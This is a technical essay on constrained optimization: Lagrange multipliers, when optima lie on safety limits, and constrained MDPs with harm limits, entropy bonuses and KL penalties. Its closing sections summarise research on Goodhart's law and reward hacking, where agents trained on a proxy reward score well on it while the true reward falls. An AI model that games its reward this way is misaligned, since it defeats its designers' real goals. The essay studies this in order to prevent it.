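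The size of a multiplier depends on the units in which its limit is written. If the verifier wrote the pipe's limit as 2x + 2y ≤ 20, its multiplier would be 1 instead of 2, but the feasible set and the optimum would stay the same. To compare how strongly an optimum presses against each limit, one can multiply each λ_i by the length of its limit's normal, which gives the gain per unit of distance that the boundary moves outwards. This is about 2.83 for both versions of the pipe's limit and 1 for x ≤ 7.

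For an AI system that maximizes performance J(π) subject to a bound b on the probability of harm, the multiplier would be the rate at which performance rises as b is relaxed. A high multiplier is a sign that the limit will come under commercial pressure. It doesn't justify relaxing the limit, because the multiplier measures only gains in J, and J normally leaves out the harm that the limit prevents.

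### Active limits with zero multipliers

Now suppose the target is (6,4), which is on the sloping edge. The controller can reach it exactly, so the objective's gradient there is zero. The limit x + y ≤ 10 is active, but its multiplier is 0, so the optimum is on the boundary without pressing against it. Loosening the limit doesn't lower the objective's minimum. Tightening it to 9.5 raises the minimum by 0.125, but this increase grows with the square of the change, so it is negligible for a very small tightening. *Theory of Constrained Optimization* calls such a limit weakly active.

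This case is also sensitive to small changes in the target. If the target moves inwards to (5.9, 3.9), the optimum is in the interior, but if the target moves outwards to (6.1, 4.1), the optimum stays at (6, 4) and the multiplier becomes 0.2. Targets exactly on the limit are exceptional, like ties, but an operator who knows that the pipe takes 10 units may well ask for exactly 10.

Zero multipliers also occur at ties in linear programs. When the objective is 3x + 3y, its gradient at (7,3) is 3·(1, 1) + 0·(1, 0), so x ≤ 7 is active there with a multiplier of zero. If the machines earn c₁ and c₂ per unit, the multiplier of x ≤ 7 at this corner is c₁ − c₂. It is zero when the earnings are equal and negative when the second machine earns more, in which case the optimum moves to (2,8).

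When a concave objective is maximized under convex limits, removing a limit whose multiplier is zero leaves the best value unchanged, because the same optimum still satisfies the KKT conditions with the remaining multipliers. This can fail without concavity. For example, if x³ is maximized subject only to x ≤ 0, the optimum is at 0, and the multiplier is zero because the slope of x³ is zero there. Removing the limit would let the objective grow without bound. A zero multiplier alone therefore doesn't show that a safety limit is unnecessary.

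Strict complementarity means that, for every limit, exactly one of the multiplier and the slack is zero. It holds for 3x + 2y at (7,3) and for the target (9,6) at (6.5, 3.5), but not for the target (6,4), where both are zero for one of the limits.

Alan Goldman and Albert Tucker proved in 1956 that every linear program with an optimum has at least one optimal choice and one set of multipliers that are strictly complementary. For 3x + 3y, the corner (7,3) doesn't qualify. The point (4.60, 5.40), where the central path ends, qualifies because x ≤ 7 and y ≤ 8 have slack there and x + y ≤ 10 has a multiplier of 3.

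Each limit of a linear program either has slack at some optimum, or is active at every optimum and has a positive multiplier in some valid set of multipliers. An operator who wants room in a particular safety limit can have it without worsening the objective in the first case but not in the second.

Curved objectives have no such guarantee, even when all the limits are linear. With the target (6,4), the problem has only one optimum and only one valid set of multipliers, and both the multiplier and the slack for x + y ≤ 10 are zero.

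## Which objectives have their best point in the interior?

The KKT conditions imply that an interior optimum of a differentiable objective must be a stationary point, and it must also be a global maximum over the feasible set. An objective can be strictly concave, saturating or bounded and still have its maximum on the boundary, though people often assume that any of these properties rules this out.

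Boundedness is the easiest of the three to dismiss, because every continuous objective is bounded on the five-sided figure. For example, 3x + 2y never exceeds 27 there, but its optimum is at a corner.

A function is strictly concave if the line segment between any two points on its graph lies strictly below the graph, except at the endpoints. A strictly concave objective has at most one optimum on a convex feasible set. If two settings tied for best, the setting halfway between them would be feasible and better than both. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, use the same argument to show that a consumer who always prefers a mixture of two equally good purchases to either one has only one best purchase. The argument does not show where the optimum is.

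### Stationary points inside the set

These four objectives all have a gradient of zero at (3,4), which is an interior point, but only the first has its optimum there:

| Objective | Shape at (3, 4) | Value at (3, 4) | Best setting | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −(x − 3)² − (y − 4)² | peak | 0 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (x − 3)² + (y − 4)² | bottom of a bowl | 0 | (7, 0) | 32 |
| (x − 3)(y − 4) | saddle | 0 | (0, 0) | 12 |
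| (3x + 2y − 17)³ | level stretch on a slope | 0 | (7, 3) | 1,000 |

The last objective is similar to x³ but has two variables. The tutorial *Mathematical methods for economic theory* makes the same point with x³, whose slope is zero at x = 0 even though it has neither a maximum nor a minimum there.

The test is simpler for concave objectives, because any stationary point inside the feasible set is optimal. To check for an interior optimum, one can therefore solve ∇f = 0 and see whether any solution satisfies every constraint with strict inequality.

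Without concavity, whether the best point is in the interior can depend on parts of the feasible set that are far from the stationary point. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of minimizing x³ − 3x, which is the same as maximizing 3x − x³. This objective has a local peak of 2 at x = 1, but it grows without bound as x becomes more negative. If the limits are −1 ≤ x ≤ 3, the peak is the optimum. If the lower limit is −3 instead, the optimum is at x = −3, where the objective is 18. The optimum moves from the peak to the boundary once the lower limit drops below −2.

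### Objectives that always rise in some direction

The simplest objectives without an interior optimum are those that increase whenever some variable increases, however slowly.

Economists use a weaker condition called local non-satiation, which holds if, for every possible purchase, there is another arbitrarily close to it that the consumer prefers. The consumer may dislike some goods, and the preferences need not have a gradient.

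Levin and Milgrom prove that a consumer spends the whole budget if there is always a preferred purchase arbitrarily close to any given one. This result is known as Walras' law. Suppose the best purchase cost less than the budget. Then every purchase close enough to it would also be affordable. The consumer would prefer one of those, so the original purchase wasn't the best.

The same proof works for the two machines. Suppose every setting with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 has a better one arbitrarily close to it that also satisfies these two constraints. Then at least one of the limits x ≤ 7, y ≤ 8 and x + y ≤ 10 is active at the optimum, because if all three had slack, the controller could move to a better setting without violating any of them.

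The requirement that the better setting have nonnegative outputs matters. The objective −3x − 2y always rises in the direction (−3, −2), so its optimum is also on the boundary, but at (0,0), where both machines are off and all three upper limits have slack. Any improvement on (0,0) would require a negative output, so the condition fails there.

### Convex objectives

A convex objective favours extremes. Suppose each machine becomes more efficient the more it runs, so that earnings are x² + y². An even split of the pipe's capacity, (5,5), earns 50, while (7,3) earns 58 and the best setting, (2,8), earns 68.

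The general result is the Bauer maximum principle. Border (2019) proves a version of it in *Extreme sets*, showing that a continuous convex function on a closed, bounded convex set has a maximum at some extreme point, which is a corner in the sense used here.

For a polygon the proof takes two steps. The first is that every point p of the polygon is a weighted average of corners. Draw a line from any corner v through p until it leaves the polygon at a point q. Since q is on an edge, it is a weighted average of the two ends of that edge, and p is a weighted average of v and q. For (3,4), starting from the corner (0,0), the line leaves the figure at about (4.29, 5.71), on the sloping edge, and the result is

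(3, 4) = 0.30·(0, 0) + 0.32·(7, 3) + 0.38·(2, 8).

The second step, which the lecture notes *Solutions of Linear Programs* give in one line, uses convexity. If p is the average of corners v₁, v₂ and so on with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, then

f(p) ≤ w₁f(v₁) + w₂f(v₂) + … ≤ the largest of f(v₁), f(v₂), …

The first inequality is convexity applied to an average of several points. The second holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So some corner is at least as good as p. For x² + y² at (3,4), the objective is 25, the weighted average over the three corners is 44.4, and the largest of the three values is 68.

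Border warns that the principle does not make every maximum an extreme point. The linear objective 3x + 3y is convex, yet every point on the sloping edge maximizes it. But a convex objective can have an interior maximum only if it is constant over the whole feasible set. Suppose p is an interior maximum and q is any other feasible point. Because p is interior, the segment from q to p can be extended slightly beyond p to another feasible point r. Then p lies between q and r, so f(p) is at most a weighted average of f(q) and f(r). Neither exceeds f(p), so both equal it.

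The corner result does not require full convexity. Hager and Hungerford (2013), in *Optimality conditions for maximizing a function over a polyhedron*, cite a theorem by Tardella that the objective only has to be convex along the directions of the feasible set's edges. In the plane, a line drawn through any feasible point parallel to an edge leaves the feasible set at two boundary points. Because the objective is convex along this line, at least one of these boundary points is no worse than the original point. That boundary point lies on an edge, and by the same reasoning at least one of the edge's two corners is no worse.

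The objective xy is neither convex nor concave, because it curves upwards in the direction (1, 1) and downwards in the direction (1, −1). Without the pipe's limit, the feasible set would be a rectangle with horizontal and vertical edges. The objective is linear along those edges, so a corner must be optimal. That corner is (7,8), with a value of 56. The pipe's limit adds an edge in the direction (1, −1), where the objective curves downwards. The best setting is now (5,5), which lies between that edge's two corners and has a value of 25, compared with 21 and 16 at the corners. A new safety limit can thus change the kind of optimum as well as its position.

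Edge directions also make some optima easier to check. A box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners, but its edges point in only 20 directions, counting opposite directions as one. Checking whether a point is locally optimal can be computationally intractable for a general quadratic objective. If the objective is convex along the edges, however, Hager and Hungerford show that the work grows only with the square of the number of edge directions.

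### Peaks and rising costs

The objective −(x − 4)² − (y − 3)² has its best point in the interior. Its gradient, (8 − 2x, 6 − 2y), is zero only at (4,3), and the objective is concave, so this is the global maximum. This setting leaves a slack of 3 in x ≤ 7, 5 in y ≤ 8 and 3 in x + y ≤ 10, so all the multipliers are zero. The verifier could lower the pipe's limit from 10 to anything above 7 without changing the controller's choice.

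This result depends on where the peak is as well as on the objective's shape. The objective in the previous section, with its target at (9,6), had exactly the same shape but a different peak, and its optimum was on the boundary, along the sloping edge.

Few objectives come with a target written into them. More often a peak appears because costs rise faster than benefits. The earlier example of wear is one case of

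3x + 2y − a(x² + y²),

where a is a positive number that measures how fast wear grows (0.1 in the earlier example). This objective is strictly concave for every a > 0. Its gradient is zero at (1.5/a, 1/a), so heavier wear brings the peak closer to (0,0):

| Wear a | Unconstrained peak | Best setting | Active limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (15, 10) | (7, 3) | x ≤ 7 and x + y ≤ 10 |
| 0.2 | (7.5, 5) | (6.25, 3.75) | x + y ≤ 10 |
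| 0.25 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | x + y ≤ 10, with a multiplier of zero |
| 0.5 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | none |

The optimum is at the corner (7,3) when a is at most 1/8, moves along the sloping edge as a rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and is in the interior when a is above 1/4. The optimum is therefore interior only if the cost of an extra unit rises to equal its earnings before the controller reaches any limit. If wear is mild, the controller still runs the pipe at full capacity.

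The objective also has to include the cost of wear. If a = 0.5 but the controller maximizes only 3x + 2y, it will choose (7,3), where true earnings are −2, instead of (3,2), where they are 6.5.

### Saturating objectives

A saturating objective keeps rising towards a ceiling it never reaches. An example is

1 − exp(−(3x + 2y)/10),

which could be the probability that the two machines together meet an uncertain demand. It is concave, and it is always below 1. At (3,4) it is about 0.817 and at (7,3) about 0.933.

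Its optimum is still (7,3). The gradient is exp(−(3x + 2y)/10) times (0.3, 0.2), which becomes very small as output grows but is never zero. More generally, the objective is an increasing function of 3x + 2y, so any two settings rank in the same order under both objectives, and the best setting is the same. Boyd and Vandenberghe list applying an increasing function to the objective among the transformations that turn a problem into an equivalent one. Taking a logarithm, a square root or an S-shaped curve of a score therefore never moves the optimum away from a limit.

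Saturation reduces the multipliers from 2 to about 0.0134 on x + y ≤ 10 and from 1 to about 0.0067 on x ≤ 7. Their ratio is unchanged, but both are smaller because the objective now runs from 0 to 1 and is already most of the way to 1. Loosening the pipe's limit from 10 to 10.5 would raise the objective by only 0.0064. An exact optimizer will still go to the limit, even though the controller gains little there, because it pursues any gain, however small.

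An inexact optimizer may stop before reaching the best point. If the divisor in the exponent were 2 instead of 10, the objective at (3,4) would be within about 0.0002 of its ceiling, and a search that accepts any setting within 0.001 of the best value could stop there or equally at (7,3). The slack would result from the search's tolerance and starting point, and a more precise search would remove it.

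Saturation is more useful in combination with a cost. Even so, the optimum need not be interior. Suppose that each unit of output from either machine costs 0.05, so the objective is

1 − exp(−(3x + 2y)/10) − 0.05(x + y).

For the gradient to be zero, 0.3 times the exponential and 0.2 times the exponential would both have to equal 0.05, which is impossible. The optimum is about (5.97, 0). The controller never uses the second machine because the first contributes more per unit at the same cost. The textbook section *Mathematical cleanup* states that a consumer buys none of a good only if the first small amount brings no benefit, and that under concavity this condition is also sufficient. Here the first small amount of y would bring in 0.033 per unit and cost 0.05 per unit.

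If the benefit from each machine levels off separately, both can be worth running. With the benefit 2 − exp(−0.3x) − exp(−0.2y) and a cost of 0.1 per unit, the gradient is zero at about (3.66, 3.47), in the interior. Without the cost, the objective would again have no stationary point, so the optimum would be on the boundary.

### Slopes that are infinite at zero

The objective ln x + ln y is strictly concave, so each extra unit from a machine adds less than the one before. Its gradient, (1/x, 1/y), is never zero, so the optimum is on the boundary. On the sloping edge, the controller gains by shifting output to whichever machine produces less, until both produce 5. At (5,5) the gradient is (0.2, 0.2), which is 0.2 times the normal of the pipe's limit, (1, 1), so the KKT conditions hold. Since the objective is concave, (5,5) is the optimum.

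This optimum is on one limit but well away from x = 0 and y = 0. The slope in x grows without bound as x approaches zero, so a small first amount is always worth having, whatever it takes from the other machine. This is one of the Inada conditions, named after Ken-Ichi Inada, who introduced them in a 1963 paper on economic growth. Waddle's *Math Refresher* (2015), notes for a macroeconomics course, explains that an infinite slope at zero is sufficient but not necessary to keep the limits x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 from binding. For example, the optimum of the peaked objective above is also away from x = 0, although the slope there is only 8.

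The condition doesn't keep the best point off any other limit. With the objective 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln y, the best division of the pipe's capacity would be (8,2) if there were no limit x ≤ 7. With that limit, the best setting is (7,3), the same corner as for 3x + 2y.

An exercise by Waddle shows the same gap in an economic setting. A person divides h hours between work and leisure l, earns a wage w per hour, and has some other income. Waddle asks for the best choice under two objectives, a linear one and log(c) + γ log(l), where c is consumption and γ is the weight on leisure. Under the logarithmic objective, the best choice never has zero consumption or zero leisure. But leisure can't exceed h hours, and this limit can still bind. If h is 24, w and γ are both 1, and the other income is 30, the person would choose 27 hours of leisure without the limit, so the best feasible choice is 24 hours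 of leisure and no work.

Goenka and Nguyen (2020), in *General existence of competitive equilibrium in the growth model*, study a growth model that includes this choice. In their view, the strong conditions that rule out corner solutions in such models are often poorly justified, and they prove that an equilibrium exists without assuming the Inada conditions or strict concavity. Economists who assume that corners don't occur may be doing so more for convenience than because it describes how people behave.

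The full Inada conditions also require the slope to fall towards zero as the quantity grows. Acemoglu (2024), in *Economic Growth Lectures 2-3*, applies both parts to capital and labour and describes them as important for the existence of interior equilibria, though they can be relaxed considerably. The two parts work together once each unit has a price. Since the slope falls continuously from infinity to zero, it equals any given positive price at some quantity. For example,

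ln x + ln y − c(x + y)

has its peak at (1/c, 1/c). At a price of c = 0.25 this is (4,4), which is interior. At c = 0.1 it is (10,10), which the limits exclude, and the best feasible setting is (5,5) again. The Inada conditions guarantee that a peak exists at every positive price, but a verifier's limits may still cut it off.

### Capped objectives

A capped objective stops rising at a set level. Suppose the controller maximizes min(3x + 2y, 18), so that earnings above 18 don't count. Every feasible setting that earns at least 18 is then optimal, and these settings cover about 39% of the five-sided figure. They include interior points such as (4,4), which earns 20, and the corners (7,0), (7,3) and (2,8).

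The objective is constant beyond the line 3x + 2y = 18, so its gradient is zero there and every interior point of this plateau satisfies the stationary-point test. Points on the line are also optimal, although the objective has a kink there and no gradient.

The size of the plateau depends on the cap. With a cap of 26, the plateau is a thin triangle next to (7,3) that covers about 0.6% of the figure's area. At 27, only (7,3) reaches the cap, and above 27 the cap has no effect. The plateau includes interior points only if the cap is lower than the best value the limits allow, so a designer who doesn't know that value may set a cap that never applies.

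If the controller can reach the cap, its task becomes a feasibility problem in which it has to find any setting that earns at least 18. The setting it finds depends on how it searches. If it starts with both machines off and follows the gradient uphill, it stops in the interior, at about (4.15, 2.77), where it first reaches the plateau. If it starts at (7,3), it stays there.

Linear programming solvers break these ties in the ways described earlier, and one that returns corners never returns an interior setting, although the plateau contains many. To give such a solver the capped problem, one adds a variable t and maximizes it subject to t ≤ 3x + 2y, t ≤ 18 and the five original limits. A corner of this three-dimensional set needs three independent active limits. At most two of them can be new, so at least one original limit is active. The corners with t = 18 have (x, y) at (6,0), (7,0),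 (7,3), (2,8) or about (0.67, 8), all on the boundary of the five-sided figure.

By the same count, a corner solution to a problem with 1,000 variables and a capped linear objective has at least 999 of the original limits active, only one fewer than without the cap. The cap allows an interior solution, but something else, such as the choice of algorithm, has to select it. An interior-point method without crossover would tend to the plateau's analytic centre, which in the two-machine example is about (4.76, 3.62) and leaves a slack of 1.6 in the pipe's limit.

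### Why "boundary" depends on the description

Any problem can be rewritten with an added variable t so that every optimum is on the boundary. Instead of maximizing f(x), one can maximize t subject to t ≤ f(x) and the original limits. Boyd and Vandenberghe call the equivalent for minimization the epigraph form. At any optimum of the new problem, t = f(x), because otherwise t could increase. The limit t ≤ f(x) is therefore active, and the optimum is on the boundary of the enlarged set.

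This includes the peak at (4, 3), where f is 0. The optimum of the enlarged problem is (4, 3, 0), which must lie on the boundary because the new objective, t, is linear. But x and y are the same as before, and all five limits on the machines still have slack. So in a sense optimization always ends on a boundary, but that boundary may be only the graph of the original objective, f.

A different rewriting can turn a boundary optimum into an interior one. The first machine alone has the limits 0 ≤ x ≤ 7 and the objective 3x. If the controller sets a dial u that gives output x = 7 − u², the objective becomes 21 − 3u² and the only limit left is −√7 ≤ u ≤ √7. The optimum is u = 0, a stationary point in the middle of this interval, although the machine still runs at its verified maximum of 7.

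Whether an optimum counts as interior can depend on how the problem is described, as economists' usage shows. Levin and Milgrom call a choice on the budget line an "interior solution" if the consumer buys some of both goods, and a "corner solution" if the consumer buys none of one of them. They assume the consumer spends the whole budget, so only the limits at zero matter. Waddle makes the change of description explicit by using the budget to eliminate y, which leaves a problem in x alone. Doing the same for ln x + ln y with a total output of 10 gives ln x + ln(10 − x), which peaks at x = 5, inside the remaining limits 2 ≤ x ≤ 7. The point (5,5) is therefore an interior optimum in this description, although it lies on the boundary set by the pipe's limit in the original one.

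It is more useful to ask whether a safety limit is active. At (5,5), the pipe carries its limit of 10 units however the problem is written. Asking this also distinguishes safety limits from other constraints. At (5.97, 0), the optimum of the saturating objective with a cost of 0.05, the controller is on the boundary only because the second machine can't have negative output. The pipe has a slack of about 4, and the first machine about 1.

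The following table gives the location of the optimum for each shape, where "boundary" and "interior" refer to the five-sided figure:

| Shape | Example | Best setting | Location and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stationary point | 3x + 2y | (7, 3) | always on the boundary |
| Convex, not constant | x² + y² | (2, 8) | always on the boundary, with at least one optimal corner |
| Increasing function of another objective | 1 − exp(−(3x + 2y)/10) | (7, 3) | wherever the other objective has its optimum |
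| Infinite slope at zero, always rising | ln x + ln y | (5, 5) | on an upper limit, but never at x = 0 or y = 0 |
| Concave with a peak | −(x − 4)² − (y − 3)² | (4, 3) | interior if and only if the peak is |
| Earnings minus rising costs | 3x + 2y − a(x² + y²) | (3, 2) for a = 0.5 | interior if and only if a > 1/4 |
| Capped | min(3x + 2y, K) | any setting that earns at least 18, for K = 18 | both interior and boundary points are optimal if 0 < K < 27, and the tie-breaking rule decides |

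## What changes when the choice is a policy that acts over time?

So far the controller has chosen a single setting whose result was certain. An AI agent usually acts many times, and chance affects what follows each action. It chooses a policy, and the policy's reward and harm are averages over many possible histories. These averages are linear in a suitable set of variables, so the problem becomes a linear program again, even when the score for each outcome is curved or capped.

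### Policies as points in a polytope

A Markov decision process is a standard model of such problems. It specifies a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

The occupancy measure η of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state:

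η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t), summed over all t.

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the expected total reward of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all s and a.

This is linear in η. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives the short proof for problems with a fixed number of steps, which need no discount.

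Suppose a pump is either sound or worn, it starts sound, and γ = 0.9. Running a sound pump gently earns 2 and keeps it sound. Running it hard earns 5 but leaves it worn at the next step. A worn pump can run hard again, which earns 3 and keeps it worn, or stop for a repair, which costs 1 and makes it sound. Under every policy, the discounted frequencies add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Policy | Sound, gentle | Sound, hard | Worn, hard | Worn, repair | Total reward |
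|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Always hard | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 32 |
| Hard, then repair | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 21.6 |

These policies are deterministic, meaning they never randomize. Their occupancy measures are the corners of a triangle, and every other policy's occupancy measure lies in that triangle. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in general, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

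This follows from the corner theorem's count of active limits. No frequency can be negative, and each state adds one balance equation, which sets the frequency of being in the state equal to the chance of starting there plus γ times the frequency of moving there. With S states and A actions, there are S·A frequencies and S equations. A corner needs at least S·A active limits, and the equations supply only S, so at least S·A − S frequencies are zero and at most S are positive. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one positive frequency, so each has exactly one and the policy always takes the same action there. Since the objective is linear, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and for the pump it is to run hard all the time.

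### Adding a limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds limits on other averages, such as the expected number of accidents. These limits are linear in η for the same reason the reward is. A limit on the probability of harm also has this form if the first harm ends the episode and nothing is discounted, because the expected number of harms then equals the probability that a harm occurs. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that has to use as little power as possible while keeping its average data queue below a threshold.

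The simplest case has one decision. A fast plan earns 10 and has a 5% chance of causing harm, while a slow plan earns 6 and causes none. The probability of harm may not exceed 1%. If the agent uses the fast plan with probability p, it earns 6 + 4p on average and causes harm with probability 0.05p. The limit allows p up to 0.2, so the best policy uses the fast plan 20% of the time, earns 6.8 on average and reaches the 1% limit. Raising the limit by one percentage point would let p rise by 0.2 and average earnings rise by 0.8, so the multiplier is 0.8 per percentage point.

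Neither deterministic plan is optimal here. The harm limit cuts off part of the polytope and creates new corners where the agent randomizes. With K harm limits, up to K of the limits active at a corner can be harm limits, so at most S + K frequencies are positive and the policy needs at most K more actions than a deterministic one. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives a bound of this kind from Eitan Altman's 1999 theory of constrained decision processes. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that K limits on long-run average costs never require randomizing in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the bound on extra actions to discounted problems with infinitely many states.

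Suppose that running the pump hard while it is worn is dangerous, and that the discounted frequency of doing so may not exceed 3. The optimum gives weight 1/3 to "always hard" and 2/3 to "hard, then repair", for a total reward of about 25.1. A single policy can produce the same frequencies. As Singh and colleagues explain, its probability of taking an action in a state is that action's share of the state's total frequency. Here the agent always runs a sound pump hard. Because there is one limit, it randomizes in one state, running a worn pump hard 49% of the time.

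The agent can also randomize once, at the start. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result by Feinberg and Rothblum that, for one class of decision processes with W limits, drawing one of W + 1 deterministic policies at random is optimal, where each policy differs from the next in a single state. The two pump policies differ in this way. The average is the same, but the risk differs between runs. In the one-decision example, four runs in five carry no risk and one carries a 5% chance of harm, five times the limit. People who object to a 5% chance in any single run should apply the limit to each plan separately, which would leave only the slow plan, which earns 6.

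An optimum can lie on the boundary of this polytope without using up the harm limit. If the fast plan's risk were 0.5%, the agent would always use it and leave half of the allowed harm unused. The optimum would still be on the boundary, but only because the slow plan's probability can't be negative. A harm limit is active at every optimum if every policy that would be best without it violates it. If an optimum left slack in the limit, the agent could shift a little weight to one of those policies and earn more.

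Corners also make such policies easier to learn. A randomized policy can be changed by any small amount, so there are always policies only slightly worse than the best, but there are only finitely many corners, so the best corner beats the next best by a definite gap. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) uses this gap to learn a policy within ε of the optimum from a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/ε, where earlier methods needed 1/ε².

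### Why a cap on outcomes doesn't create slack in the harm limit

The shape of the objective mattered for the two machines because the controller chose outcomes directly. A policy chooses probabilities of outcomes, and its expected utility is

Σ P(outcome) · u(outcome).

The utility u may be capped, saturating or peaked, but the probabilities still enter linearly.

If rewards above 8 don't count, the fast plan is worth 8 and the average is 6 + 2p. Allowing one more percentage point of harm then raises the average by 0.4, half as much as before, but the agent still uses the fast plan 20% of the time. It also does so if u is the logarithm of the reward, or any other function that gives 10 a higher value than 6. A cap at 6 makes the plans equally good, so every p from 0 to 0.2 is optimal.

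So an outcome can be well inside its limits even when the policy that produces it takes all the risk of harm allowed. Suppose the controller has to bring the two machines to the setting (4,3), which leaves slack in all five limits. It scores 10 if it gets there by a deadline and 0 otherwise. A slow start-up succeeds 60% of the time. A fast one always succeeds but has a 5% chance of causing a pressure surge on the way. The expected scores are again 6 and 10, so the best policy uses the fast start-up 20% of the time, which brings the chance of a surge to the full 1% allowed. Neither the interior target nor the bounded utility gives the agent a reason to take less than the permitted risk.

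Capping the average reward instead of the reward from each outcome can also create slack. If the objective is min(6 + 4p, 6.4), every p from 0.1 to 0.2 is optimal, and all of these except 0.2 leave slack. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each harm can create slack too. The agent uses all of the allowed 1% if the penalty is below 80, and none of it if the penalty is above 80, because the slow plan is then better.

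### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Many training methods add a curved term to the objective, and this term is curved in the probabilities themselves. One such term is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. For the two plans the objective becomes

6 + 4p + α[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

where α is the weight of the bonus. The slope of the entropy is infinite at p = 0 and p = 1, so the best policy always gives both plans some probability, much as ln x + ln y kept both machines running. Without the harm limit, the optimum is p = 1/(1 + e^(−4/α)), which is above 50% for every α. The harm limit allows only 20%, so it always binds. The bonus even raises the price of harm, to 0.8 + 0.28α per percentage point, because p = 0.2 is less random than the bonus favours.

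The other common term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from a reference policy. If the reference uses the fast plan with probability q, the objective is

6 + 4p − β[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

and without the harm limit the optimum multiplies the reference's odds of using the fast plan by e^(4/β). With q = 0.05 these odds are 1 to 19. The limit corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, which are 4.75 times as high, so the penalty leaves slack once β exceeds 4/ln 4.75 ≈ 2.57.

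| Weight of the term | Fast plan with entropy bonus, no harm limit | Fast plan with KL penalty, no harm limit | Harm with KL penalty and the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 74% | 1% |
| 4 | 73% | 13% | 0.63% |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 0.36% |
| 100 | 51% | 5.2% | 0.26% |

The slack depends on the reference as well as the curvature. The penalized agent always uses the fast plan more than the reference does, so a reference that used it 20% of the time or more would never leave slack, however large β was. An entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty with a reference that chooses all actions equally often, so its effect depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the slow plan were listed as nine versions, the equal mixture would use the fast plan only 10% of the time, and a bonus with α above about 4.9 would leave slack in the harm limit, even though the plans were the same.

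A logarithmic barrier creates slack more directly. Adding μ ln(1 − 5p), where 1 − 5p is the slack in percentage points of harm, gives an optimum with a slack of 1.25μ. With μ = 0.1, the agent earns 6.7 instead of 6.8 and causes harm with probability 0.875%. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) proves a lower bound on how far such a barrier keeps a trained policy from the limit. The method stays within the limits during learning but needs more samples.

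### When the reward is only a proxy

The polytope also helps to explain Goodhart's law, the informal rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a proxy reward that approximates what the designers want, and the law predicts that the true reward will first rise and then fall as training on the proxy continues. Karwowski and colleagues explained this pattern geometrically.

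The five-sided figure can stand in for the polytope. Suppose the proxy is 3x + 2y, the true reward is x + 3y, and the controller starts at (3, 4), always moving in the feasible direction that raises the proxy fastest. It first moves in the direction (3, 2) until it reaches the pipe's limit at (4.8, 5.2), where the true reward has risen from 15 to 20.4. Because of the limit, it then follows the sloping edge to (7, 3). Along this edge the proxy keeps rising, but the true reward falls to 16.

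In the interior, the path of steepest ascent runs parallel to the proxy's gradient, so the true reward rises as long as the two gradients are less than 90° apart. In that case, losses can begin only after the path meets the boundary, and even then they may not occur. If the true reward were 3x + y, for example, it would rise along both parts of the path. Each further deflection brings a new risk that the true reward will fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, which helps to explain why more optimization makes losses more likely. In their account, the boundary is the limit of what any policy can achieve in the environment, but a safety limit adds another face to the polytope and can deflect the path in the same way.

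To see how common the pattern is, they generated small decision processes: grids, cliff walks, trees and processes with random transitions. In each run they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two into ten increasingly inaccurate proxies. They then trained on each proxy with growing intensity, for example by weakening an entropy bonus. This produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on their mix of artificial problems, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail.

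They also derived a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the true gradient and the proxy's gradient is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of its gradient. In the example that length is 3.61, so for θ = 40° the threshold is 2.3. The controller gains 3.61 per unit on the first part of the path but only 0.71 along the edge, so it stops when it reaches the boundary at (4.8, 5.2), before the corner.

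In the experiments the rule removed every drop. It also gave up a lot of true reward, because it stops early enough to prevent a drop for any true reward function within the angle θ of the proxy. The average loss was about 10% in random processes and 44% in cliff walks. The median loss in random processes was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounts for most of the loss there. In some runs stopping early raised the true reward, as intended. The guarantee requires a correct upper bound on θ. If the designers overestimate the proxy's accuracy, the result can be as bad as without the rule.

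Later work keeps the policy near a trusted one instead of stopping early. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared two ways of doing this in five environments where training without a penalty led to reward hacking, meaning that the agent scored well on the proxy at the expense of the true reward. The first penalized changes in the action probabilities, and the second penalized changes in the occupancy measure. In two environments, glucose monitoring and pandemic mitigation, penalizing changes in the action probabilities never improved on the trusted policy's true reward.

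The two penalties can differ because a small change in action probabilities can cause a large change in the occupancy measure. Suppose the trusted policy always runs a sound pump gently but would run a worn one hard. A policy that differs only by running the sound pump hard 10% of the time spends 47% of its discounted time with a worn pump, a state the trusted policy never reaches.

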